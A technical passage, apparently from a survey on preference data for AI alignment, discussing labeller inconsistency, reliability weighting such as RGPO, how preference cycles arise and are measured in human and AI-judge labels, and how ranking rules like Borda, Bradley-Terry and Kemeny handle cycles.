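In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of answers. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone with no preference. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or careless reading.

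Four proposed tests of a labeller's consistency are repeating an item later, changing its wording, reversing the order of the answers, and asking several questions about the same underlying value. None of these detects a labeller who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developer means "informative".

The data are ratings, although the argument is about comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. One person rated a standard reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

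The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, judging for themselves whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable view. They selected only inconsistent ratings, so these figures do not show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. A rating can also change when the preference has not, because a person who scores more generously one day may give both answers in a pair higher scores and still prefer the same one.

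The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers compared ratings of prompts they considered equivalent but that were worded differently. Two requests about reverse-engineering an app had almost equal average ratings, 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of people rated them more than 30 points apart.

For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% of ratings differed by that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. So more votes would remove the inconsistency from the average in the app example but not in the reactor example. However, the reactor requests may not be fully equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown.

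Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of removing inconsistent labellers. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. When they simulated majority votes among groups of five labellers, filtering out people with high inconsistency changed the verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

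The more consistent half of labellers gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so the filter also made the labels stricter. Stricter labels are not necessarily better, because people who rate two prompts on one theme very differently may have noticed a real difference, while those who rate everything on a theme near 100 have little room to vary. Using only the less consistent half also changed some verdicts, so part of the effect may come simply from changing who votes. The researchers say it is unknown whether this filtering improves reward models.

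One objection is that variable choices still contain useful information. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat this as a weak preference for A, equal to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right when the person is weighing legitimate considerations that vary with context, but say it is wrong when the person has no preference or the choice depends on something irrelevant. For example, someone who always picks the answer on the right will also choose A 75% of the time if A appears there in 75% of the comparisons.

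### Weighting labels by reliability

Instead of removing unreliable labellers, a developer can give their labels less weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with a method called RGPO, which works on datasets with several votes per pair:

1. The program estimates the true label for each pair (A, B or tie) from the votes.
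2. It estimates how often each labeller gives the right answer for each kind of true label, then uses these estimates to revise the labels. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.
3. It drops pairs whose most likely label is a tie.
4. It gives each remaining pair a weight that rises with agreement among reliable labellers, and multiplies the pair's DPO loss by this weight.

The weighting is mild. With a scaling coefficient of 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.50. If five equally reliable labellers vote 3–2, their pair has a weight of 0.51, so it still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

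The relabelling has a larger effect on the data. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% under ordinary vote counting to 29%, so training used far fewer pairs. Huang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B with Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests:

| Training method | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 45.2% |
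| RGPO without the agreement weights | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 46.6% |

Dropping the labels that labellers had marked as least confident achieved about half the gain and required no estimate of reliability. The benefit of RGPO also varied between models. With Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 78.2% to 77.1% but slightly improved results on another benchmark.

RGPO infers a labeller's reliability from agreement with other people, not from whether the labeller gives the same answer when asked again. A labeller who consistently prefers concise answers may therefore receive a low score because most others prefer long ones. If most labellers share a bias, it will make them look more reliable. HelpSteer2 lacks labeller identities, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the list instead, but votes in the same position may come from different people.

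Asking labellers some questions twice would measure their consistency directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5% to 8% of each labeller's items repeats, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. This is enough repeats to spot someone who guesses, but not to rank ordinary labellers precisely. With 20 repeats, a labeller who repeats 68% of choices in the long run will often score from 58% to 78%. The two answers being compared should also swap sides the second time, because a labeller who always clicks on the right would otherwise appear perfectly consistent.

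## How cycles arise and how they are measured

A labeller who answers inconsistently will sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A, even without a cyclic preference. Cycles can also arise when labellers guess or change criteria between pairs, or when labels from people who disagree are pooled. The cause matters because collecting more votes will remove some cycles but only strengthen the evidence for others.

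### Noise

If three answers are equally good and a labeller picks the winner of each pair by flipping a coin, a cycle appears 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles.

Real differences in quality lower this rate less than one might expect. Suppose labellers choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 69% of the time, which fits the Bradley-Terry model. With one vote on each pair, the chances of the two cycles are:

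A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31 = 0.11

B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69 = 0.11

Single votes form a cycle 22% of the time even though one ranking underlies all the choices, so a cycle in raw labels does not prove that anyone has intransitive preferences. If 25 labellers vote on each pair and the majority decides, the rate falls to about 4%.

Whenever the Bradley-Terry model fits, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction. Cycles that run mostly in one direction are therefore better evidence against the model than the mere presence of cycles.

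Cycle rates can also help explain why labels change. A labeller who repeats 68% of choices may be picking the response they like less by mistake 20% of the time, which produces a cycle in 16% of triples (0.2 × 0.8). Or they may be guessing on 64% of pairs, which produces a cycle in 22% of triples if those pairs are scattered at random.

Noise is more likely to produce a cycle when the set of answers is larger. If a labeller decides each of the ten pairs among five answers by coin flip, at least one cycle appears 88% of the time.

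### Forced guesses and unnoticed differences

A labeller may see that A is better than C but notice no difference between A and B, or between B and C. In 1956 Luce described such preferences as a semiorder, in which each item has a value and a person prefers one item to another only if its value is higher by more than a threshold. If A, B and C have values of 3, 2 and 1 and the threshold is 1, only A and C differ enough.

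With a tie button, this labeller records two ties and one preference, so there is no cycle. Under forced choice, the labeller must guess on the two tied pairs and will pick both B over A and C over B a quarter of the time. Combined with the real preference for A over C, those guesses form a cycle.

A second criterion can make the cycle permanent. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants if their IQ scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one. The same kind of rule can apply to answers. Suppose a labeller goes by accuracy when it differs by more than one point and by clarity otherwise:

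| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

A labeller might choose the clearer of two responses unless they differ greatly in accuracy. The labeller then chooses A over B and B over C because the chosen response is clearer each time, though slightly less accurate. These small losses in accuracy add up, so the labeller chooses C over A for accuracy. The rule is sensible if small differences in accuracy are hard to judge, but it produces the same cycle every time, however many votes the developer collects.

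### Criteria that change from pair to pair

A labeller may also switch criteria because a particular pair draws attention to one of them. Suppose three answers have honesty ratings of 4 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, and B is more helpful than C. A labeller who compares B with C on helpfulness and the other two pairs on honesty will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A labeller can use several criteria without producing cycles. If the labeller keeps the weights on honesty and helpfulness fixed across comparisons, each answer has one total score and no cycle can arise.

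Researchers have built cyclic data on purpose by switching the criterion used to compare answers from one pair to the next. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took answers from UltraFeedback with ratings on four criteria and chose the criterion for each pair so that the preferences formed a cycle. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) did the same with three criteria and, in a second dataset, added an answer that beat the others on all three. These datasets show that ordinary ratings can produce cycles when the criterion changes between pairs. They don't show how often people switch criteria, because the researchers chose the criteria themselves.

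### Uneven attention

In Xing's formula, the log-odds of a choice equal a default plus attention multiplied by the true gap. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and C has a polished style that adds 0.5 to its log-odds in every comparison. Labellers check C closely when they compare it with B but hardly at all when they compare it with A:

| Pair | Attention × true gap | Effect of C's style | Log-odds | Vote |
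|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 × 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| B over C | 1.0 × 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| A over C | 0.1 × 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 43% |

Most labellers choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, although the true values rank the three in a consistent order. The style bonus could not cause this cycle without uneven attention, since a constant bonus for C fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which such cycles cannot occur.

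People differ greatly in how strongly a real difference affects their choices. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A given difference affected the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. If people like these judge different pairs in a preference dataset, a single set of scores may not fit their pooled votes, even when they all agree on the ranking.

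### Majorities of consistent people

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person is consistent and makes no mistakes. In the Condorcet paradox, three equal groups produce two-thirds majorities that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a similar example with three people and concludes that the Bradley-Terry assumption then holds only if the labels all come from one of them.

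This kind of cycle appears more often as the number of votes per pair grows. If each pair gets one label, from a labeller drawn at random from these groups, the three labels form a cycle a third of the time, not far above the 25% for coin flips. With 25 labellers per pair, the majorities form a cycle 88% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry example above, the same increase in votes reduced the cycle rate from 22% to 4%.

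The paradox depends on a particular pattern of disagreement. If three labellers each hold one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in only 12 of 216 cases (5.6%). Some kinds of disagreement rule out a cycle. Suppose labellers differ only in their ideal answer length, and each prefers answers closer to that ideal. Then nobody ranks the medium-length answer last, and an odd number of such labellers can't produce a majority cycle. In Condorcet's example, by contrast, a third of the voters rank each answer last.

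Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, call preferences of this kind single-peaked and look for them in a benchmark of language models, with measures of performance in place of voters. On formal logic questions, three measures ranked three models as follows:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
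| Answer length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. But in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. These cycles come from measures rather than people, but a labeller who picks whichever answer is better on two of three criteria would produce cycles in the same way.

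### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed testing a judge's consistency by having the judge compare every pair of items, then counting the triples that form a cycle, known as circular triads. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and applies it to AI judges.

Nobody has to inspect the triples one by one. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples. For n items, this gives:

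circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all items

Suppose a labeller compares five answers and follows the ranking A, B, C, D, E in nine of the ten pairs, but chooses E over A. The answers have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so they beat both other answers in 3, 3, 1, 0 and 0 triples respectively. Those seven triples are consistent, and the remaining three of the ten are circular triads. Each circular triad consists of A, E and one of the other answers.

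Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of this count to the largest possible count. The largest count is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of items and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. For five items it is 5, so this labeller's coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

If the labeller's only departure had been to choose B over A, there would be no circular triads and the coefficient would be 1, because swapping two neighbours just produces a different ranking. Cycles appear when the mistake is about items further apart in the ranking. A coefficient of 1 also doesn't mean that the choices are right, since a labeller who always picked the longer answer would get a 1 too.

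The coefficient also depends on the number of items. For an odd number of items, n, a labeller who chooses by coin flip has an average coefficient of 3/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three items, 0.5 for five and 0.03 for 99. A coefficient of 0.5 would therefore be the average for random choices with five items, but strong evidence of a consistent order with 99.

The method needs a winner for every pair, so the rule for breaking ties affects the number of cycles counted. If a labeller calls three answers equal and the developer settles each pair by a coin flip, a cycle appears 25% of the time. If the developer always picks the answer that comes first in one fixed list, no cycle can appear.

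Labellers rarely compare every pair in a large dataset, so Pokharel and colleagues use only the triples for which all three comparisons exist. The cycle rate among these triples is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all triples if the choice of pairs does not depend on which option would win. If the developer collects labels for a random half of the pairs, about an eighth of the triples are complete.

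### The loop test

When the data include many votes per pair, a researcher can also measure how large each preference is. Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the vote shares exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared items.

If labellers choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 69.2%, the log-odds are 0.41 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and −0.81 for C over A. These add up to zero, apart from rounding. If labellers choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 72%, the sum is 0.85 + 0.41 − 0.94 = 0.31, so no set of scores can produce those percentages.

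Not every loop needs to be checked, because the larger ones are combinations of smaller ones. The number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of items, plus one. A unanimous vote has infinite log-odds, so Xing adds half a vote to each side, which turns a 10–0 result into 10.5 to 0.5.

Real vote shares never add up to exactly zero, because each varies a little by chance. A researcher therefore has to calculate how large the sums would be by chance alone if the Bradley-Terry model were true.

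### Splitting votes into a ranking part and a cyclic part

The loop test can be extended to measure how far the votes depart from a single score for each answer. Any set of log-odds divides in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part that runs around loops. For three answers with equally many votes per pair, the cyclic part has the same size on every pair, one third of the loop sum. In the 70–60–72 example, it is about 0.10. Subtracting it leaves log-odds that fit scores exactly.

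The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original log-odds. The cyclic share is the fraction of that total that comes from the cyclic part.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) shows that votes can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. The table applies the paper's reasoning to log-odds. The ranking part is the same in every row (0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.8 for A over C), while the cyclic part grows.

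| Cyclic part | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cyclic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 69% | 0% | Bradley-Terry fits |
| 0.1 | 62% | 62% | 67% | 3% | strong transitivity holds |
| 0.4 | 69% | 69% | 60% | 33% | only weak transitivity holds |
| 0.8 | 77% | 77% | 50% | 67% | A and C are level |
| 1.2 | 83% | 83% | 40% | 82% | majority cycle |

In this example, the majorities form a cycle only when the cyclic share exceeds two thirds. A much smaller share rules out an exact Bradley-Terry fit.

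With four or more items, the split does not show which triples are responsible. For example, a cycle among B, C and D has the same effect on the votes as a certain combination of three cycles that all include A. Singh and Davidov look for the explanation that needs the fewest cycles, which is an assumption about the data that cannot be confirmed from the votes.

### The Chatbot Arena test

Xing applied this split to votes from Chatbot Arena. The original data had 57,477 contests between 64 language models. He left out ties (31% of the contests) and kept only pairs of models that had at least 100 decided votes and belonged to one connected group. This left 15,001 votes on 32 models and 74 of their 496 possible pairs, which formed 43 independent loops.

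The cyclic share was 4.2%. To see how much chance alone would produce, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times, with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. A share of 4.2% or more would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time (p = 0.008).

Noise alone would therefore produce more than half of the measured share, and the rest is small. After correction for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible one bit. The result doesn't show that any three models form a majority cycle, although a small overall share could include a few cycles among closely matched models.

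The evidence also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing treated each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and with a lower minimum number of votes per pair the excess was no longer statistically significant. He suggests that many uninformative votes dilute the cyclic pattern. With ties left out, the result held for minimums of 50 votes (p = 0.046) and 200 votes (p = 0.008).

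Xing attributes the excess cycles to uneven attention, which should matter most where answers are hard to judge. The excess was largest for coding requests, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, but this could be chance (p = 0.088). It was smaller for creative requests and absent for mathematical ones, which fits the explanation poorly if mathematical answers are also hard to check.

Xing notes that the data can't establish the cause, because they pool votes from many people and prompts, and the platform chose which models to pair. Pooling prompts can create a Condorcet paradox with prompts in place of voters. For example, three models may each win on a different third of the prompts, and the pooled votes can then form a cycle. The test is therefore evidence against giving each model a single score. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it could still fit the votes on every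 individual prompt.

### Do individuals have cyclic preferences?

Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether one person's preferences can form a cycle. Tversky tried to produce such preferences with five gambles. Gamble *a* offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so gamble *e* offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the prize as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so small differences in the chance were easy to overlook.

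Tversky tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose initial choices suggested a cycle. These eight compared every pair 20 times over five weeks and could not declare a tie. One student chose *a* over *b* in 75% of trials, *b* over *c* in 85%, *c* over *d* in 80% and *d* over *e* in 85%, but *e* over *a* in 85%. The log-odds around this loop add up to 7.7 instead of zero.

Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. One student said he chose the higher prize when the gambles were similar and the better chance of winning when they were very different. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

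Tversky designed the gambles to produce cycles and preselected the students. He did not claim that people's preferences are usually cyclic. When he widened the differences in probability between neighbouring gambles, the number of students out of 36 who showed the pattern in a short test fell from 13 to 6.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews the dispute that followed. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. With a corrected test, only one of the eight students clearly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

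In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober made a more basic objection. They proposed that a person always has a transitive ranking in mind, but that the ranking changes from one occasion to the next. For up to five items, choices fit this account if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

By their test, at least six of Tversky's eight students fitted this model. Regenwetter later summed up the evidence as "consistent with variable, but transitive, latent preferences". *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same model to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe.

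Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a preference. Tversky defined it as what a person chooses more than half the time. Suppose someone's ranking is A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. This person has a cyclic preference by Tversky's definition but is transitive every day by Regenwetter's, and the choices just satisfy the triangle inequality: 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other. For example, if 90% of votes favor A over B, 90% favor B over C and 60% favor A over C, the shares satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but break the triangle inequality.

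The changing-ranking model does not explain all of the data. The student described above chose *a* over *c* 70% of the time, *c* over *e* 60% and *a* over *e* 15%, so 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 is 1.15, which exceeds the model's limit of 1. Ranyard and colleagues report a later statistical analysis that found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's students, and against the changing-ranking model for three. Four replications with similar gambles found strong evidence against the changing-ranking model for about a quarter of participants.

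Researchers also disagree about what produces the cycles. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any rule of the kind Tversky described, in which people ignore small differences. Ranyard and colleagues found that the choices of about a fifth of participants better fitted a model in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in chance. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* calls violations of transitivity relatively scarce. On this evidence, a minority of people have stable cycles when the choices are likely to produce them, but the experiments can't show how often cycles occur in ordinary comparisons.

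The dispute matters less for reward models. If each label in a dataset comes from a different person, the ranking behind the labels varies from person to person, much as it varies from day to day in the changing-ranking model. The majorities in the pooled labels can therefore form a cycle whichever side is right.

### Individual labellers of AI outputs

Nobody appears to have published a count of cycles in individual labellers' judgements of AI outputs. Counting them would require the same person to compare three answers to one prompt in three separate pairs. In most preference datasets, each person either saw only one pair per prompt or ranked the answers, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M*, but tested only AI judges for cycles.

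*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposed such a count as a cheaper check on labellers than repeating questions, but illustrated it only with made-up data. With a tie option, a labeller can answer three pairs in 27 ways, of which 13 are transitive. Only two of the other 14 are full cycles. Six consist of two ties and one preference, which is how someone who can't notice small differences would answer. A developer who counts every failure of transitivity would therefore mark down labellers for honestly reporting ties.

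Forced choice avoids that problem, but Amidei considers the check unsuitable for it because random answers to a triple are transitive 75% of the time. A developer would need many triples per person. Even in 20 triples, or 60 comparisons, a labeller who guesses would produce five cycles on average, and one who has a firm ranking but slips on 20% of comparisons would produce about three. The labeller with the ranking would often produce more cycles than the guesser by chance.

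Amidei adds that the check works only if labellers apply one fixed criterion. Preference labels usually concern overall quality, so a labeller who switches between criteria such as accuracy and clarity may produce a cycle without being careless.

### AI judges

Language models can compare every pair of answers cheaply, so researchers have far more data on cycles in AI judges than in human ones. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had several models compare all six pairs in sets of four answers. On average, 4.9% of the sets contained a cycle, and the highest rate was 6.7%.

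Coin flips would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets, so these judges were far from guessing. But a judge with a consistent ranking who picked the wrong winner in a random 1.7% of comparisons would also produce cycles in 4.9% of sets. The rate alone can't show whether the judges' preferences were cyclic or slightly noisy.

When Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for one judge, the most accurate set (85.7%) produced the most cycles (6.7%) and the least accurate (76.8%) produced the fewest (2.3%). Ties may partly explain this. The researchers counted a tie as a wrong answer when they measured accuracy but left it out when they looked for cycles, so instructions that led to more ties would lower both figures.

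Reported rates also depend heavily on the measure. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 67.96% of answers were in at least one cycle for the model Qwen2.5-Max, which is not the share of triples that form a cycle. If seven answers follow a perfect ranking except that the last beats the first, that one comparison out of 21 puts all seven in a cycle. The share of answers in a cycle is then 100%, although only five of the 35 triples are circular. Yu and colleagues also counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order of the answers, and allowed cycles to include ties.

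A similar dispute about measurement arose in brain research. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected in a commentary on the study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* that its index of intransitivity was not based on any model of how people choose. They reclassified the participants using tests based on such models.

Researchers disagree about how much of the inconsistency in AI judges is noise. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles improved model rankings and training, and concluded that most cycles were noise. That inference is weak, because removing real cycles could also help a method that needs a ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) attributes cycles among closely matched models to inherently non-transitive judging criteria. But noise would also produce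 the most cycles among close matches, so this pattern fits both explanations.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the noise explanation more directly. The researchers had seven language models compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the longer-lived isotope, and the person a runaway car should hit. The models answered repeatedly, with four wordings and both orders of each pair. In nearly every case, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than random variation around one ranking could explain. Violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

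The language model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model switches between several consistent rankings, which would be a Condorcet paradox within one model. Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

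The test does not measure how common cycles are, because choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle, as in the 69–69–60 row of the table above. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put almost all its weight on a single ranking, so mixed rankings cannot explain the inconsistency there.

Pokharel and colleagues add that a judge can be consistent within one round of comparisons but unstable between rounds. For example, a judge that draws a new random ranking each round never produces a cycle, but its rankings carry no information about the options. In their tests on decisions about homelessness services and emergency care, a Llama model had the highest coefficient of consistency, while a Qwen model's rankings varied least between runs.

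## Turning comparisons with cycles into a ranking

No ranking can match every majority in a cycle, so any ranking method has to contradict at least one of them. Methods differ in which majorities they contradict, so the same votes can produce different winners.

Suppose 100 labellers compare three answers:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60–40 |
| B against C | B wins 62–38 |
| C against A | C wins 70–30 |

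This can be another Condorcet paradox. The votes come out this way if 30 labellers rank the answers A > B > C, 32 rank them B > C > A, 30 rank them C > A > B, and 8 rank them C > B > A.

### Four methods, one set of votes

| Method | A | B | C | Ranking | Votes overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland (contests won) | 1 | 1 | 1 | all level | – |
| Borda (votes won) | 90 | 102 | 108 | C, B, A | 152 |
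| Bradley-Terry (score) | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.11 | C, B, A | 152 |
| Kemeny | – | – | – | B, C, A | 128 |

Copeland's rule counts how many pairwise contests each answer wins. Here each answer wins one and loses one, so all three tie. They would still tie if C had beaten A by 99 to 1, because the rule ignores the size of each majority.

Borda's rule ranks answers by the total votes each wins against all the others. C gets 70 votes against A and 38 against B, a total of 108. C comes first because of its large win over A, even though most labellers preferred B to C. The final ranking contradicts two of the three majorities.

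Fitting the Bradley-Terry model takes several rounds. *RankJudge* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which gives each answer a strength (the exponential of its score) and updates it repeatedly:

new strength of i = wins of i / sum over opponents k of [votes between i and k / (strength of i + strength of k)]

If every strength starts at 1, A's first update is 90 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 0.90. B moves to 1.02 and C to 1.08. Further rounds spread the strengths slightly more, until their logarithms settle at the scores in the table. The fitted model predicts that C beats A 56% of the time, B beats A 54% of the time and C beats B 52% of the time.

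Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. The ranking B, C, A contradicts the 38 votes for C over B, the 30 for A over C and the 60 for A over B, 128 in total. The next-best ranking, C, A, B, contradicts 132. If three labellers switched from B to A in the comparison between A and B, the ranking C, A, B would win instead, and the top answer would change from B to C.

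Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Statistically, this is the ranking most likely to be true if one true ranking exists and every vote has the same better-than-even chance of agreeing with it. That justification doesn't apply when labellers really disagree, as in the example of 100 consistent people, because there is no single true ranking.

### Cost as the number of items grows

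Copeland's and Borda's rules need one pass through the table of pairs. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 items have 4,950 pairs and 1,000 items have 499,500. A Bradley-Terry fit makes a similar pass in every round. *RankJudge* stops the fit when no item's strength changes by more than a millionth, or after 1,000 rounds.

Kemeny's rule takes much more computation. Ten items have 3.6 million possible rankings, and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A program can avoid checking each ranking by working out the best order for every subset of the items, but 20 items have about a million subsets and 50 have about 10¹⁵. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

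Approximations are quick to compute, however. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses a known result that sorting items by the number of votes against them overrules at most five times as many votes as the best ranking. When every pair has the same number of votes, this sorting gives the Borda order. In the example, the Borda order overrules 152 votes, 19% more than the 128 overruled by Kemeny's ranking.

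### What Bradley-Terry does with a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle, so training finds the nearest set of scores and discards the rest of the pattern. In the vote table, the log-odds around the loop are 0.41, 0.49 and 0.85, which sum to 1.74. Subtracting a third of this sum from each pair's log-odds leaves score gaps of 0.18 for B over A, 0.09 for C over B and 0.27 for C over A. The fitted gaps are slightly smaller, at 0.16, 0.08 and 0.24, because the model fits probabilities rather than log-odds.

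The cyclic part makes up 90% of the pattern in this example, measured by sums of squares. Nothing in the final scores reveals this.

The discarded part can change a ranking even when the majorities form no cycle, as in Xing's example of uneven attention, where the Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A. The log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C, in small units. When log-odds are small, the fit is almost the same as ordinary least squares, so the scores a, b and c minimise:

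(a − b − 1)² + (a − c − 1)² + (b − c − 5)²

Only differences matter, so c can be zero. Setting the slopes to zero gives 2a − b = 2 and 2b − a = 4, so a = 8/3 and b = 10/3.

| Pair | Log-odds in the votes | Fitted gap | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −8/3 | 5/3 |

The score differences fall short of each pair's margin by the same amount, 5/3, in the same direction around the loop. B's large win over C raises B's score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

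### Why the choice of pairs matters

The least-squares sum weights each squared error by the number of votes on its pair. If the pair A and B has k times as many votes as each of the other pairs, A's lead over B is (k − 2)/(k + ½).

| Votes collected | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | −0.67 |
| A–B twice as often as the others | 0 |
| A–B three times as often | 0.29 |
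| No votes on A–C | 1 |
| No votes on B–C | 1 |
| No votes on A–B | −4 |

When one pair is missing, no loop remains and the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly. This fit is misleading in the last row, where B scores 4 higher than A even though most people would choose A in a direct comparison.

In the vote table at the start of this section, any of the three answers can rank first, depending on which pair is left out. Without the C–A votes, the Bradley-Terry ranking is A, B, C. Without the A–B votes it is B, C, A, and without the B–C votes it is C, A, B.

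Near-copies of an answer have a similar effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of B that labellers treat exactly like B, and collects 100 votes on every pair. The Borda totals are now 152 for each version of B, 150 for A and 146 for C. C drops from first place to last because its loss to B now counts twice.

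Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many others similar to them. If the two versions of B share the weight of one answer, the Bradley-Terry ranking returns to its original order. The developer first needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and different measures can give different rankings.

Adding an item can also reverse the order of two others, even if it isn't a copy of either. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on history questions by averaging their places for accuracy, response time and answer length. When they added Llama 2, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's measurements had changed. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude down a place on response time but not GPT-3.5. Additions like this reversed the order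 of existing models in 44 of 57 subjects.
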